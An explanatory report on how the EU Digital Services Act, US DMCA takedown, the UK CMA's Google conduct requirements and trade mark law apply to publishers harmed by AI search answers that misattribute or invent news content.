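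## Platform notice systems: the EU Digital Services Act and US copyright takedown

Press regulators can act only against publishers that have agreed to their rules, but online platforms have legal reasons to deal with complaints about what their users post. In a notice-and-action procedure, someone reports a specific item, such as a defamatory post or a pirated film, and the platform must assess it and decide whether to remove it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, sets out a procedure for all kinds of illegal content. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets out one for copyright.

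Both procedures handle far more complaints than any press council. However, they are designed for material supplied by someone other than the platform, which doesn't describe an AI assistant's answer well.

### A complaint under the DSA, article by article

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets any person or organisation report a social network post they consider illegal, such as a false and defamatory claim about a company. The notice must explain why the post is illegal, give its exact location, normally a web address, and include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. The platform must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. The Act sets no deadline in days, but it requires more than Apple, OpenAI or Perplexity promise people who use their feedback forms.

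If the platform removes the post or makes it less visible, Article 17 entitles the person who wrote it to a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the law or platform rule that the post broke, and whether the platform used automated tools to decide.

Both the complainant and the author can then appeal for free through the platform's internal complaints system under Article 20, for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, so the platform cannot fully automate them.

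Article 21 adds an outside appeal. National regulators certify dispute settlement bodies that are independent of the platforms and have relevant expertise, and the complainant chooses one. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The complainant pays little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Unlike IPSO's reviewer, who can consider only whether the process was flawed, the body reviews the platform's decision itself. But its ruling does not bind the platform, which may leave the post up even after losing. The complainant can go to court at any stage.

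Under Article 22, platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a regulator has approved for their expertise in finding illegal content. A trusted flagger that sends too many poor notices can lose the status. Under Article 23, platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone else who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

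According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in roughly the first two years after the Act took full effect in 2024. Platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. Very few disputes go on to the dispute bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

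People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these reversal rates do not mean that platforms get a third or a half of all their decisions wrong. Most of the appeals probably came from users contesting restrictions on their own posts or accounts. The figures show that an appeal can be worth making, but not how often someone who reports a false statement succeeds.

### Illegal, or only false

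A notice under Article 16 must concern illegal content, which the Act defines as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. A false statement is not illegal merely because it is false. The German news site Tagesschau, for example, could easily prove that Perplexity was wrong to credit it with calling Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian. To send a valid notice, Tagesschau would also have to name a law that the answer broke, such as a rule on unfair competition or one protecting a company's reputation, and explain how the answer broke it.

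Most of the errors that concern publishers would fail this test. An answer that credits Yahoo with a *USA Today* article, drops an important qualification or presents a 2006 report as current is usually lawful. However, some true statements would pass it, because naming the young victim of a crime can be illegal in some countries.

Under the Act, a notice gives a hosting company legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This test is hard to meet for a misattributed answer, because it is often unclear whether the answer is illegal even when the mistake is obvious.

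Google made this kind of argument in a Munich case in 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that AI Overviews associated them with subscription traps and fraud. The overview cited a law firm's warning about a different company (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google argued that it was liable only for obvious violations brought to its attention, and that the publishers' notice had not shown one. It said it could not know whether the publishers were connected to the suspect firms.

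### Who supplied the answer

The Munich court, LG München I (2026), treated AI Overviews as Google's own content and rejected Google's view that it was only displaying other people's information. Google therefore could not use the DSA's exemptions from liability, which protect companies that transmit or store what others provide. The Act's introductory text excludes from them information that comes from the company itself.

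The German legal scholars Oster and Busch (2026) reached the same conclusion for AI search in general. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, an opinion for Germany's media regulators, they argue that an assistant's answer is normally its provider's own content. This is clearest when the model invents something, but they think it also applies when the model condenses and mixes real sources. They see a possible exception where users can clearly tell that the system is only reproducing someone else's words. On this reasoning, an exact quotation with a link might count as the publisher's content, while the altered "savage pay cuts" quotation would be Perplexity's.

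In July 2026 the regulators' joint licensing and supervision commission, ZAK, adopted this position for AI Overviews and Perplexity. Its chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said that "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers", according to a report carried by Euronext. Google said it would appeal both this decision, according to the Taiwanese report *德國判 Google AI 概覽屬自有內容 歐盟恐改寫其 600 億美元搜尋業務* (葉, 2026), and the Munich ruling, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. All three opinions come from one country, and the scholars were writing for the regulators, but the Act's wording supports them. It defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. An assistant's user supplies a question, and the developer's system writes the reply.

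If the answer is the developer's own content, the developer loses its protection from liability, but the complainant can't use the notice procedure in Article 16, which applies only to hosting services. Articles 20 to 22 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' content to the public at the users' request. An answer that one person receives in a private conversation does not fit that description. Oster and Busch identify this as a gap in the law. An AI search engine may fall under the Act without having to offer anyone the procedures that the Act requires for a comment on Facebook.

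The gap makes some sense for seriously unlawful statements. Legislators created notice procedures because a platform cannot be expected to know about every post, but an author is answerable in court from the start. The gap is a problem when a false attribution is harmful but lawful, because the publisher then has neither a notice procedure nor a legal claim.

The Act's classification of search engines is unclear even without AI. The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which is broad enough to include an assistant that searches the web. But it recognises three types of intermediary (services that transmit, temporarily store or host information) without stating which type a search engine is. Its introductory text leaves this to case-by-case assessment. Oster and Busch would treat search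 engines as a fourth type, in which case the hosting rules would not apply automatically. They consider the links beside an answer to be third-party content, so the same page can contain material covered by two sets of rules.

Some assistant answers do have their own web address. Each public reply by Grok, xAI's assistant, on the social network X has one, and ChatGPT users can publish a conversation at a link that OpenAI stores. A complainant could identify these answers in a notice, though a company might still dispute whether a user "provided" text that its own model wrote. The ordinary procedure also applies to an illegal Facebook post that contains a screenshot of a false answer, but removing the post would not change the assistant's later answers.

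The table summarises how far each duty reaches. The last column is an interpretation, since courts have tested little of it.

| Article | Who must comply | What it provides | Does it reach a private, misattributed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All intermediary services, including search engines | A contact point that does not rely only on automated tools | Yes for AI search, but with no duty to decide a complaint |
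| 16 | Hosting services | A decision on a notice of illegal content | Probably not |
| 17 | Hosting services | Reasons for the user whose content the company restricted | Probably not, since no user supplied the answer |
| 20–22 | Online platforms, except small firms | Internal complaints, outside dispute bodies, priority for trusted flaggers | Probably not |
| 34–35 | Designated very large platforms and search engines | Yearly assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Yes, but only as part of a pattern |

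### ChatGPT's designation and the duty to assess risks

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they do not yet apply as of early December 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI and the Commission have both treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024.

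ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But many ChatGPT answers involve no search, and the Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the chat function will ever receive its own designation. They argue that OpenAI's risk assessment may still have to cover the chat function, because the assessment must include "related systems" as well as the search service. An assessment limited to answers that involved a search would leave out news errors that arise because ChatGPT did not search, as probably happened when it denied the raid on Venezuela.

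Article 34 requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media. This part of the Act suits AI misattribution best because a pattern of errors can count as a systemic risk even if the errors are lawful. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT cites sources and how this affects publishers' visibility.

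Article 35 then requires reasonable and effective measures against the risks, such as changing the algorithms or the interface. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the Commission can impose fines. Approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks. They could use it to find out, for example, how often ChatGPT names a publisher without linking to it, which outside tests cannot determine.

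None of this gives Tagesschau a decision about its own case. The company owes the assessment to the regulator and chooses the measures itself. In the EBU study, 15% of answers from all assistants badly misrepresented a source. If OpenAI reduced its rate from that level to 3%, the reduction might well satisfy an auditor, but a publisher misrepresented in the remaining 3% of answers would have no right to a correction, or even to a reply. The Commission could encourage OpenAI to create a complaints procedure as one of its measures, but the Act does not list one for generated answers.

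People can complain to their national regulator that a company has broken the Act, and can claim compensation for damage the breach caused. Both rights concern the company's duties, so a complainant would have to show, for example, that OpenAI's risk assessment was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that one answer was wrong. The regulator can also decide that an isolated error is not worth pursuing.

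### The German complaint about AI Overviews

In September 2025, German media associations, digital industry groups and non-profits filed a complaint under the DSA about Google's AI Overviews with the Federal Network Agency, Germany's DSA regulator. Google's search engine had been on the European Commission's list of very large services since 2023, so the duties on systemic risk already applied to it. MLex's *Google sees complaint over AI Overviews filed by German media* (2025) gives the grounds as lost traffic and advertising revenue, harm to media diversity and democracy, and the risk of misinformation from an opaque system. According to heise online's *AI summaries*, the coalition wanted the agency to involve the Commission, which supervises the largest services, so that the Commission could open proceedings against Google.

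The complaint was mainly about AI Overviews replacing visits to websites, a concern that publishers elsewhere shared. In the same week, Penske Media, which publishes *Variety*, sued Google over lost traffic (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). Correcting individual false answers was not the German complaint's central demand, and even if the complaint had succeeded completely, it would not have created a procedure for correcting them.

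Neither the agency nor the Commission appears to have published a decision on the complaint, but it may have had an informal effect. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems and one of the complainants, had found several overviews in September stating that Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. Nobody told the people who had read these overviews that they were out of date. In later tests, AlgorithmWatch saw fewer overviews on political topics and suggested that Google might be responding to the complaint. The timing fits, but Google changes its search engine constantly, and AlgorithmWatch could not see why the overviews had disappeared.

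AlgorithmWatch has since turned to the Act's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews damage media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. It is not neutral on the question, having called the overviews a "Traffic Killer", but data from Google would let others check its findings.

### US copyright takedown

The DMCA encourages removal by offering companies protection from copyright claims. A company that stores users' material can avoid paying damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including prompt removal after a valid notice. A similar rule protects search engines that link to infringing pages. The procedure for stored material has four main steps:

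1. The copyright owner or its agent sends a notice that identifies the work, the infringing copy and where to find it. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swear under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner.
2. The company removes the copy and tells the user who posted it. It does not have to decide whether the claim is right.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accepting the jurisdiction of a US court.
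4. The company restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has sued the user.

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes, including legal costs. The word "knowingly" makes liability hard to prove. In *Lenz v. Universal*, which concerned a home video of a child dancing to a Prince song, a US appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice. But it held that a sincere belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if the belief is unreasonable.

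Copyright takedown would not help most misrepresented publishers. Copyright protects an article's wording, not its facts or the publisher's reputation. Gemini copied nothing when it attributed claims to CBC that CBC had not made. The takedown rule for search engines covers links to infringing pages, not text written by the search engine's own model. Removal would also often be the wrong remedy, because a misrepresented publisher usually wants the link kept and the sentence changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a separate complaints channel for copyright owners.

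### What billions of takedown requests show

Copyright takedown is still the best evidence of how many complaints an automated system can process. By late 2025, copyright owners had asked Google to remove more than 15 billion web addresses from its search results, according to the company's transparency report, an average of about three million a day since the reports began. By comparison, the earlier estimate for complaints about AI news answers in the UK was 480 to 3,200 a week for all developers combined.

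The comparison shows that a large company can receive, sort and answer huge numbers of complaints, but not that it could judge them all. One copyright notice can list thousands of addresses, and both sides rely mostly on software that matches files and domain names. Pirate sites also inflate the total by reposting the same works at new addresses. To judge a complaint that an assistant distorted an article, a person or a reliable program has to compare the article with the assistant's answer.

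The smaller number of complaints would leave time for individual review. If each took an hour, 3,200 a week would occupy about 80 full-time staff across all the developers, and 480 would occupy 12. The real number could be much higher if publishers used software to find errors, but individual review seems possible at these volumes. The question of whether scale justifies having no complaints process also came up when the UK's competition regulator wrote its rule for Google.

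Speed has led to wrongful removals. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work they named, and more than a quarter gave some reason to doubt their validity. The requests date from 2013, and matching software has improved since, so the rates may be lower now.

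Some people send false notices on purpose, and journalism is a common target. In 2013 the student journalist Oliver Hotham published an interview with a group called Straight Pride UK on his blog. The group's press officer claimed copyright in the answers he had sent, and the blog's host, WordPress.com, removed the post. A US court later awarded Hotham and the host about $25,000, but the press officer, who was in Britain, never took part in the case. Other senders copy a news story to a new blog, give the copy an earlier date, and report the original as the infringement. *Over Thirty Thousand DMCA Notices Reveal an Organized Attempt to Abuse Copyright Law* (Tewari, 2022) traced this method through notices in Lumen, a public archive of removal requests.

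A correction procedure for AI answers would attract similar attempts. A politician could claim that an accurate answer misrepresented an article about a scandal, hoping that the developer would block the subject, much as OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name. In copyright disputes, the person who posted the material has a reason to object. An AI answer is less likely to be defended, because the user who received it may never learn of the complaint and the developer has little to gain by defending one sentence. The publisher of the linked article would be the best substitute. A developer could ask it whether the answer was accurate before changing anything, and give it a right to object. Accepting complaints only from the publisher or the subject of the article would also stop some abuse, but the politician could still complain as the subject.

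### An answer without an address

Under both laws, the complainant identifies a fixed item at a fixed location, but a private AI answer usually has no such location. A DSA notice should give the item's exact electronic location, and a DMCA notice should give enough information to find it. The company then knows what to examine and remove, and the complainant can check the location afterwards to confirm that the item is gone.

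The Munich publishers ran into this problem. On 20 and 26 January 2026 they found two overviews containing false claims, and on 2 February their lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied by email the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address. It directed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and one began warning users not to confuse the publishers with the suspect firms. Google argued that its system had revised the text through machine learning, so the court no longer needed to act.

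Google also objected that the publishers' request was too vague because it did not specify the search terms, but LG München I found it precise enough because the publishers had reproduced the overviews and listed the statements they wanted stopped. The court also noted that Google's autocomplete had suggested the search terms.

A notice procedure could likewise identify an AI answer by its statement instead of its web address, with a screenshot as evidence. The DSA allows this to a limited extent, since a notice can include additional information suited to the type of content. But the company would then have to stop the claim from recurring in any wording, which is much harder to do and to check than deleting a page.

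Removing a page also does nothing for people who have already read it. The DSA addresses this problem only for online marketplaces. Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns that a trader has sold an illegal product through its service must notify everyone who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. If it cannot reach them all, it must publish the information on its website. A similar rule for serious errors in AI answers would have required Apple to tell iPhone users about its false BBC alerts.

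## The UK rule for Google's AI search, and the complaints process it left out

The EU's Digital Services Act covers false attributions in AI search only as part of a wider pattern of risk. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a rule on Google that deals with attribution directly. Some publishers had asked for a way to get false attributions corrected. The CMA considered requiring a complaints process in January 2026 and again in June, but decided against it both times.

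### A rule for one company

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that company alone. The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025, consulted on a draft rule in January 2026, and imposed the final version on 3 June. The rule was the CMA's first conduct requirement, and it does not bind OpenAI, Microsoft or Perplexity.

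The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, notes that under the Act each requirement must pursue a statutory objective, belong to a closed list of permitted types, and be proportionate. Being proportionate means, among other things, being no more burdensome than the requirement's aim demands. One permitted type is a requirement to have effective processes for handling complaints from users, and the CMA counts publishers as users of Google's search engine. The CMA therefore had the power to order a complaints process for attribution, but refused to do so based on its assessment of the costs and benefits.

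The rule requires Google to give publishers controls to withhold their content from its AI products, tell them how it uses that content and how people engage with it, and take steps to attribute it properly. A "publisher" here is anyone who makes content available on the web, from the BBC to a plumber with a website.

### The duty to attribute

The attribution duty is in paragraph 8 of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the binding text. Google must "take reasonable steps" to ensure that publishers' content in its AI search features "is attributed clearly, accurately", and that users get "a clear means to access" it. In doing so, Google takes account of the need for attribution to reflect "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". It must also publish explanations of the steps it takes and of how it works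 to "ensure and measure the factuality" of the features.

Google only has to take reasonable steps, so it would not break the rule just because one AI Overview credited the wrong newspaper. A publisher would have to show that Google's methods were inadequate. The draft had required "sufficient" attribution. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* asked for "prominent" attribution instead, with the publisher's logo and a link to the specific article inside the text of the answer. The CMA replaced "sufficient" with the current wording but left the design to Google, because it thought people could legitimately disagree about the best way to show sources.

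Under note 11(b) of the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google should publish a description of how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions and what steps publishers can take to "identify Search Content that has not been attributed accurately". "Identify" could mean finding such errors or reporting them. *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA's one-page summary from August 2026, states more clearly that Google must explain how publishers can "flag inaccurate or missing attribution".

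On either reading, Google only has to describe the steps that exist. It could arguably comply by explaining how to press the thumbs-down button below an AI answer, and the note doesn't require it to reply. The notes ask Google to act on publishers' feedback only when it concerns unclear or incomplete explanations, so they don't cover a publisher's complaint that Google credited its reporting to somebody else. Google may also depart from the notes if it can show the CMA that its own approach complies with the rule.

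### Which answers the rule covers

The attribution duty applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and any other generative features inside Google's search engine. It does not apply to the Gemini assistant, which the notice puts in a separate category of "broader generative AI services". Google must explain how Gemini uses publishers' content, and publishers can withhold that content, but the rule does not require accurate attribution in Gemini's answers.

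In its January consultation, the CMA said it expected competition from other assistants to make Google attribute content effectively in Gemini, but not in search, where Google faces much less competition. The EBU study gives little support to the expectation about Gemini. Gemini already faced this competition in mid-2025 and still had by far the most sourcing problems of the four assistants tested, although the test's instructions probably inflated its figure.

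The rule covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK benefits when Google shows an AI Overview to someone in London, but not when it shows the same overview to someone in Oslo. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the new controls worldwide. Those controls let publishers withhold content, but the attribution duty will still cover only answers shown in the UK.

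### The deadlines and what Google must publish

Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI search answers. Until then, the rule requires Google only to let them withhold whole directories, such as a newspaper's sport section.

Google announced in March 2026 that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI search features. By August, according to the CMA, it was rolling out parts of this control and some of the extra information for publishers. Google's explanations of attribution and factuality were due by 3 December. The main question is whether they include any way for publishers to report a false attribution other than the rating buttons that every user has.

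Google can leave commercial information out of these explanations if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. It must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. The risk that publishers would opt out because of a disclosure does not by itself count as such a harm.

Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Publishers who think Google has broken the rule can tell the CMA, which can demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation. But publishers have no right to a decision about a particular AI answer.

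### Why the CMA dropped the accuracy figures

The January draft had also referred to factuality metrics, which measure how accurate Google's AI answers are. Google objected that these metrics would reveal sensitive information to competitors, that publishers could do nothing useful with them, and that bad actors could use them to game its systems.

The CMA removed the metrics from the final notes. It accepted that generated answers are probabilistic and cannot always be completely accurate. It also thought that figures for Google alone could disadvantage the company, because nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. It had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Oumi's test of AI Overviews for *The New York Times* is consistent with that last point.

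The lack of comparable figures is a fair objection to publishing Google's, but a weaker one to giving them to the CMA in confidence, since Google must already submit a confidential version of each compliance report. The CMA could still use its formal powers to demand the figures. However, as evidence for judging the attribution duty, it mentions data on the number and frequency of links in AI answers, or evidence of users' trust. If the CMA counted links, an AI Overview that linked to a BBC article but misstated its reporting would look like a success.

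### The request for a complaints process

Publishers had raised the issue before the January consultation. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the CMA it wanted a quick way to report misleading uses of its content and a "rapid correction process". It also wanted alerts showing where its content appeared in AI answers, because it could not check the answers manually at scale. Another publisher asked for two-way communication with the relevant staff at Google.

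The CMA agreed that inaccurate answers could seriously damage publishers' reputations and harm readers. It also recognised the limits of Google's existing feedback system. Anyone who presses the thumbs-down button below an AI Overview or AI Mode answer can select "Not factually correct". Google receives hundreds of thousands of positive and negative ratings a day worldwide, and the CMA understood that Google considers them in aggregate. Publishers get no reply and cannot see the data.

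Even so, the CMA's initial view was that a complaints process would add too little to justify its cost. As a smaller step, it suggested letting publishers give "Not factually correct" as the reason when they withdraw a page through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. Because only a site's owner can make such requests, Google could tell these reports apart from ratings by ordinary users.

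Guardian Media Group, which owns *The Guardian*, replied that the CMA's word "limitations" downplayed the damage that false information about news does to reputations and public safety. It asked for a real-time complaints mechanism, especially since English law had no clear precedent on who is liable for errors in AI Overviews, but only if content stays in a model once Google has ingested it. That condition is too narrow. Publishers would need a complaints process even if Google could delete their articles from its models completely, because many errors start in the search or in the writing of the answer, not in what the model learned in training.

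The press regulator Impress submitted its *Response to the Competition and Market Authority’s (CMA) Consultation* jointly with four bodies that represent independent, online and community publishers. Most of the response concerns payment, lost traffic and search rankings. It deals with complaints about AI answers in a single sentence, but the argument is good. Without a complaints service, content ends up either inaccurate or withdrawn, and both outcomes harm users as well as publishers.

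According to the CMA's summary, Google argued that the thumbs buttons deal effectively with systemic problems because they collect so many individual reports. It added that it had every incentive to fix such problems because publishers could leave.

In June the CMA concluded that a dedicated complaints process would be "more onerous than necessary" because it could involve complaints from a "material fraction" of the several billion websites in Google's index. The CMA said the new duties would strengthen Google's incentives to attribute accurately. It added that the thumbs buttons might resolve some concerns, and that publishers who were still worried could withdraw the affected content. The CMA also did not require Google to let publishers give reasons for withdrawing a page.

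It left the question open, writing that it had not seen a convincing case "at this stage", and it has a legal duty to keep the rule under review. Few respondents had argued that publishers should be able to request corrections. The decision cites two written submissions for that view, from Guardian Media Group and Impress, along with notes from roundtable discussions. Many more publishers asked for finer controls and better data.

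### Billions of websites

The CMA's figure is the number of websites whose owners might complain. It fell from "over 20 billion" in January to "several billions" in June. When the CMA explained its refusal, it did not estimate how many complaints there would be or what handling them would cost. Most websites will rarely appear in an AI answer, and most owners will never see the answers that misrepresent them.

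If Google employed 100 people to handle complaints and each complaint took an hour, they could answer 4,000 in a 40-hour week, or about 200,000 a year. That would be enough if one website in 100,000 complained each year, using the January figure of 20 billion. Nobody knows the real rate, but the team could also handle the number of complaints estimated earlier for AI news answers in the UK. Google already processes far more copyright requests than that, though mostly with software.

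Automated complaints could overwhelm a team of that size, as IPSO's experience with the Misan Harriman coverage suggests. Google could reduce the risk by setting conditions:

- The complainant proves ownership of the website through Search Console, as the CMA suggested for withdrawals.
- The complaint includes the question, the date and a screenshot, and concerns an answer that names or links to the complainant.
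- Google replies individually to serious complaints, such as those about invented quotations or false allegations, and groups the rest by cause.

The rule already requires Google to count how often its AI search features display each publisher's content, so Google's records could support many complaints. They would help less when an answer named a publisher without linking to it. A person or a reliable program would also have to read every complaint to decide how serious it was.

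Sorting complaints by seriousness is less simple than limiting the process to members of a press regulator, but it avoids two problems. A membership rule would exclude *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, which belong to neither IPSO nor Impress. It would also give established news organisations an advantage over other websites, although the CMA wants publishers to compete on equal terms.

In January the CMA had also argued that individual complaints would be difficult to address, because AI answers vary and are hard to reproduce. This objection is stronger than the one about numbers, since hiring more staff would not solve it. But Google has acted on specific errors before, such as those in its AI Overviews about liver tests. A complaints process could require Google to investigate, make a reasonable attempt to fix the error and explain what it had done, without having to guarantee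 that the error would never return. Paragraph 8 already applies the same standard of effort to attribution in general.

### Google's incentives

AI search needs publishers' content, but until now publishers could not withdraw from AI Overviews without also losing visibility in ordinary search. The CMA argues that once they can, Google will have to treat them well enough that they stay. This will improve attribution only if publishers notice errors, are prepared to leave because of them, and make Google understand why they left.

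Publishers still have difficulty noticing errors. Guardian Media Group told the CMA that monitoring AI answers at scale was impossible without Google's help. Under the rule, publishers will get figures for how often AI search features show their content and how often users click on it, but these figures don't show what the answers contain.

Opting out can also hurt a publisher. Impress pointed out that Google has more than 90% of the UK search market, and argued that competitors who stay will displace publishers who opt out. The CMA acknowledged publishers' concerns about their bargaining position and said it would bring forward further measures if needed. Google might well worry if a large group of national newspapers left together, but probably not if a local newspaper left over one false quotation.

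Google also may not learn why a publisher withdrew a page, because a withdrawal over a false quotation looks the same as one over lost traffic. The option to give a reason in Search Console would have solved this easily. Guardian Media Group objected that copyright holders should not have to justify opting out in advance, but Google could have made the reason optional.

The CMA did not think the threat of withdrawal would be enough. It wrote in January that the new control alone "would not ensure effective attribution", so it added the duty in paragraph 8. Together, the control and the duty may well reduce errors, perhaps by more than a complaints process would. But they do not help the publishers affected by the remaining errors. Without accuracy figures, outsiders will also struggle to tell whether Google is responding to the incentives.

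### What withdrawing a page corrects

The CMA described withdrawal as "immediate redress" in a footnote to the January consultation. Withdrawal has advantages over a complaint because the publisher decides alone, does not have to prove that anything was wrong, and can stop AI search from drawing on an article that the AI keeps misrepresenting.

But withdrawal only works if the publisher's own page is involved. When Gemini attributed claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC, the answer did not link to CBC, so CBC would have had no page to withdraw. In the Munich case, the AI Overview cited a law firm's page, which the publishers could not have withdrawn and the law firm had no reason to withdraw.

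A publisher that withdraws its own page removes the accurate source but may leave the false statement in place. Google can still answer from other websites, and it does not have to remove content already used to train its models.

Withdrawing an article does not correct the error for readers or for the person described. If an AI Overview had made the error about Merseyside Police and the BBC had then withdrawn its article, nobody would have told the people who had already read the false version. The police could not have withdrawn the article themselves, and the BBC's decision would have helped them only if the false statement also disappeared.

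Google also told the CMA that page-level opt-outs, which let publishers withdraw individual pages, would not fix systemic errors because AI answers vary from one occasion to the next. Google had a reason to play down the value of these controls, since it was arguing against having to build them. But the CMA recorded Google's objection in a footnote without answering it, then cited publishers' ability to withdraw affected content as a reason for not requiring a complaints process.

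### The complaints process for search rankings

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after the publisher rule, the CMA imposed a second requirement on Google, which, unlike the first, includes complaints procedures. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI search features. Google has until 17 December to comply. The table compares the procedures for ranking with what publishers get for attribution. A manual action is a measure Google takes against a particular website, for example for spam.

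| Problem | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Manual action against a website | Give a substantive response to the publisher's request for reconsideration, with a standard of 14 business days |
| Manual exclusion from the search index | Offer an alternative dispute settlement procedure |
| Important ranking change that may harm a UK market | Accept feedback, and notify the CMA if at least 50 publishers send it within 30 business days |
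| False attribution in an AI search answer | Explain how publishers can flag it |

The CMA did not explain why it treated ranking and attribution differently, but the documents suggest some reasons. A manual action is a decision about an identified website, so Google can look it up, explain it and reverse it. Google already reconsidered penalties for spam and offered dispute settlement in the EU, and it supported including both in the UK rule, so the extra cost was probably small. Many respondents had also backed a complaints process for ranking.

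Under the ranking procedures, a publisher has no right to an individual answer if Google's automated systems push its article down the results. The CMA also excluded feedback that concerns only one publisher's position relative to another's. A false attribution is more like an automated drop in ranking than a manual penalty, because a system produces it without anyone at Google making a decision about that publisher. In that respect, the CMA was fairly consistent in leaving out a complaints process for false attributions.

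But the ranking rule weakens the argument about billions of websites, because the same websites can complain about their ranking. Google warned that the draft ranking rule could force it to log every complaint about every change. The CMA responded by narrowing the grounds for complaint and adding the 50-publisher threshold that Google had suggested. It could have narrowed a complaints process for attribution similarly, for example by limiting it to invented quotations and claims the publisher never made.

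A threshold of 50 publishers would not help with most false attributions, which affect one publisher at a time. It would suit a change that affects many publishers, such as AI Overviews starting to credit republished copies instead of the original articles. Publishers might be able to report such a change under the ranking rule, because it covers how Google ranks and presents results within AI answers. The CMA counts each title in a newspaper group as a separate publisher, so a group with 50 titles could reach the threshold alone, but independent local newspapers would have to find 50 that shared the complaint.

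## Claims in court and to data protection authorities

A misrepresented publisher with a valid legal claim is entitled to a court decision on its own case, which the UK rule for Google does not provide. The court can order a company to stop repeating a statement or to pay for the damage. But no law gives a general right to sue for being misquoted. Publishers have mostly relied on trade mark law, while the people and businesses described in false answers have used defamation and data protection law.

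### Trade marks and invented articles

A newspaper's name is usually a trade mark, a sign that identifies the source of a product to customers. The Lanham Act, the US trade mark statute, gives the newspaper two possible claims when someone puts that name on text it never published.

Dilution law protects famous marks from uses that make them less distinctive or harm their reputation. The owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was confused or that it lost money. But a mark counts as famous only if the general public across the United States widely recognises it, which *The New York Times* can probably show and most local newspapers cannot. A claim for false designation of origin doesn't require a famous mark, but the owner must show that people are likely to be confused about where something came from or whether the owner approved it.

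A developer can reply that it used the name only to refer to the newspaper, which the law generally allows. This defence is good for an accurate citation but much weaker for an invented article, because the name is then a false label on the developer's own text.

*The New York Times* included a dilution claim when it sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, in a case mainly about copyright. In one of its examples, someone asked an OpenAI model for an essay on newspaper reports linking orange juice to a type of cancer. The model cited a January 2020 *Times* article that did not exist. The request contained a false premise, so OpenAI could blame the user for part of the error.

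In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed claims of unfair competition but let dilution claims go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) shows that the dilution ruling concerned a parallel suit by the *Daily News* and other newspapers. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 Stein allowed another dilution claim in the same group of cases, over the use of famous marks in AI output that contained none of the owner's content. Such use is misattribution, but at this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

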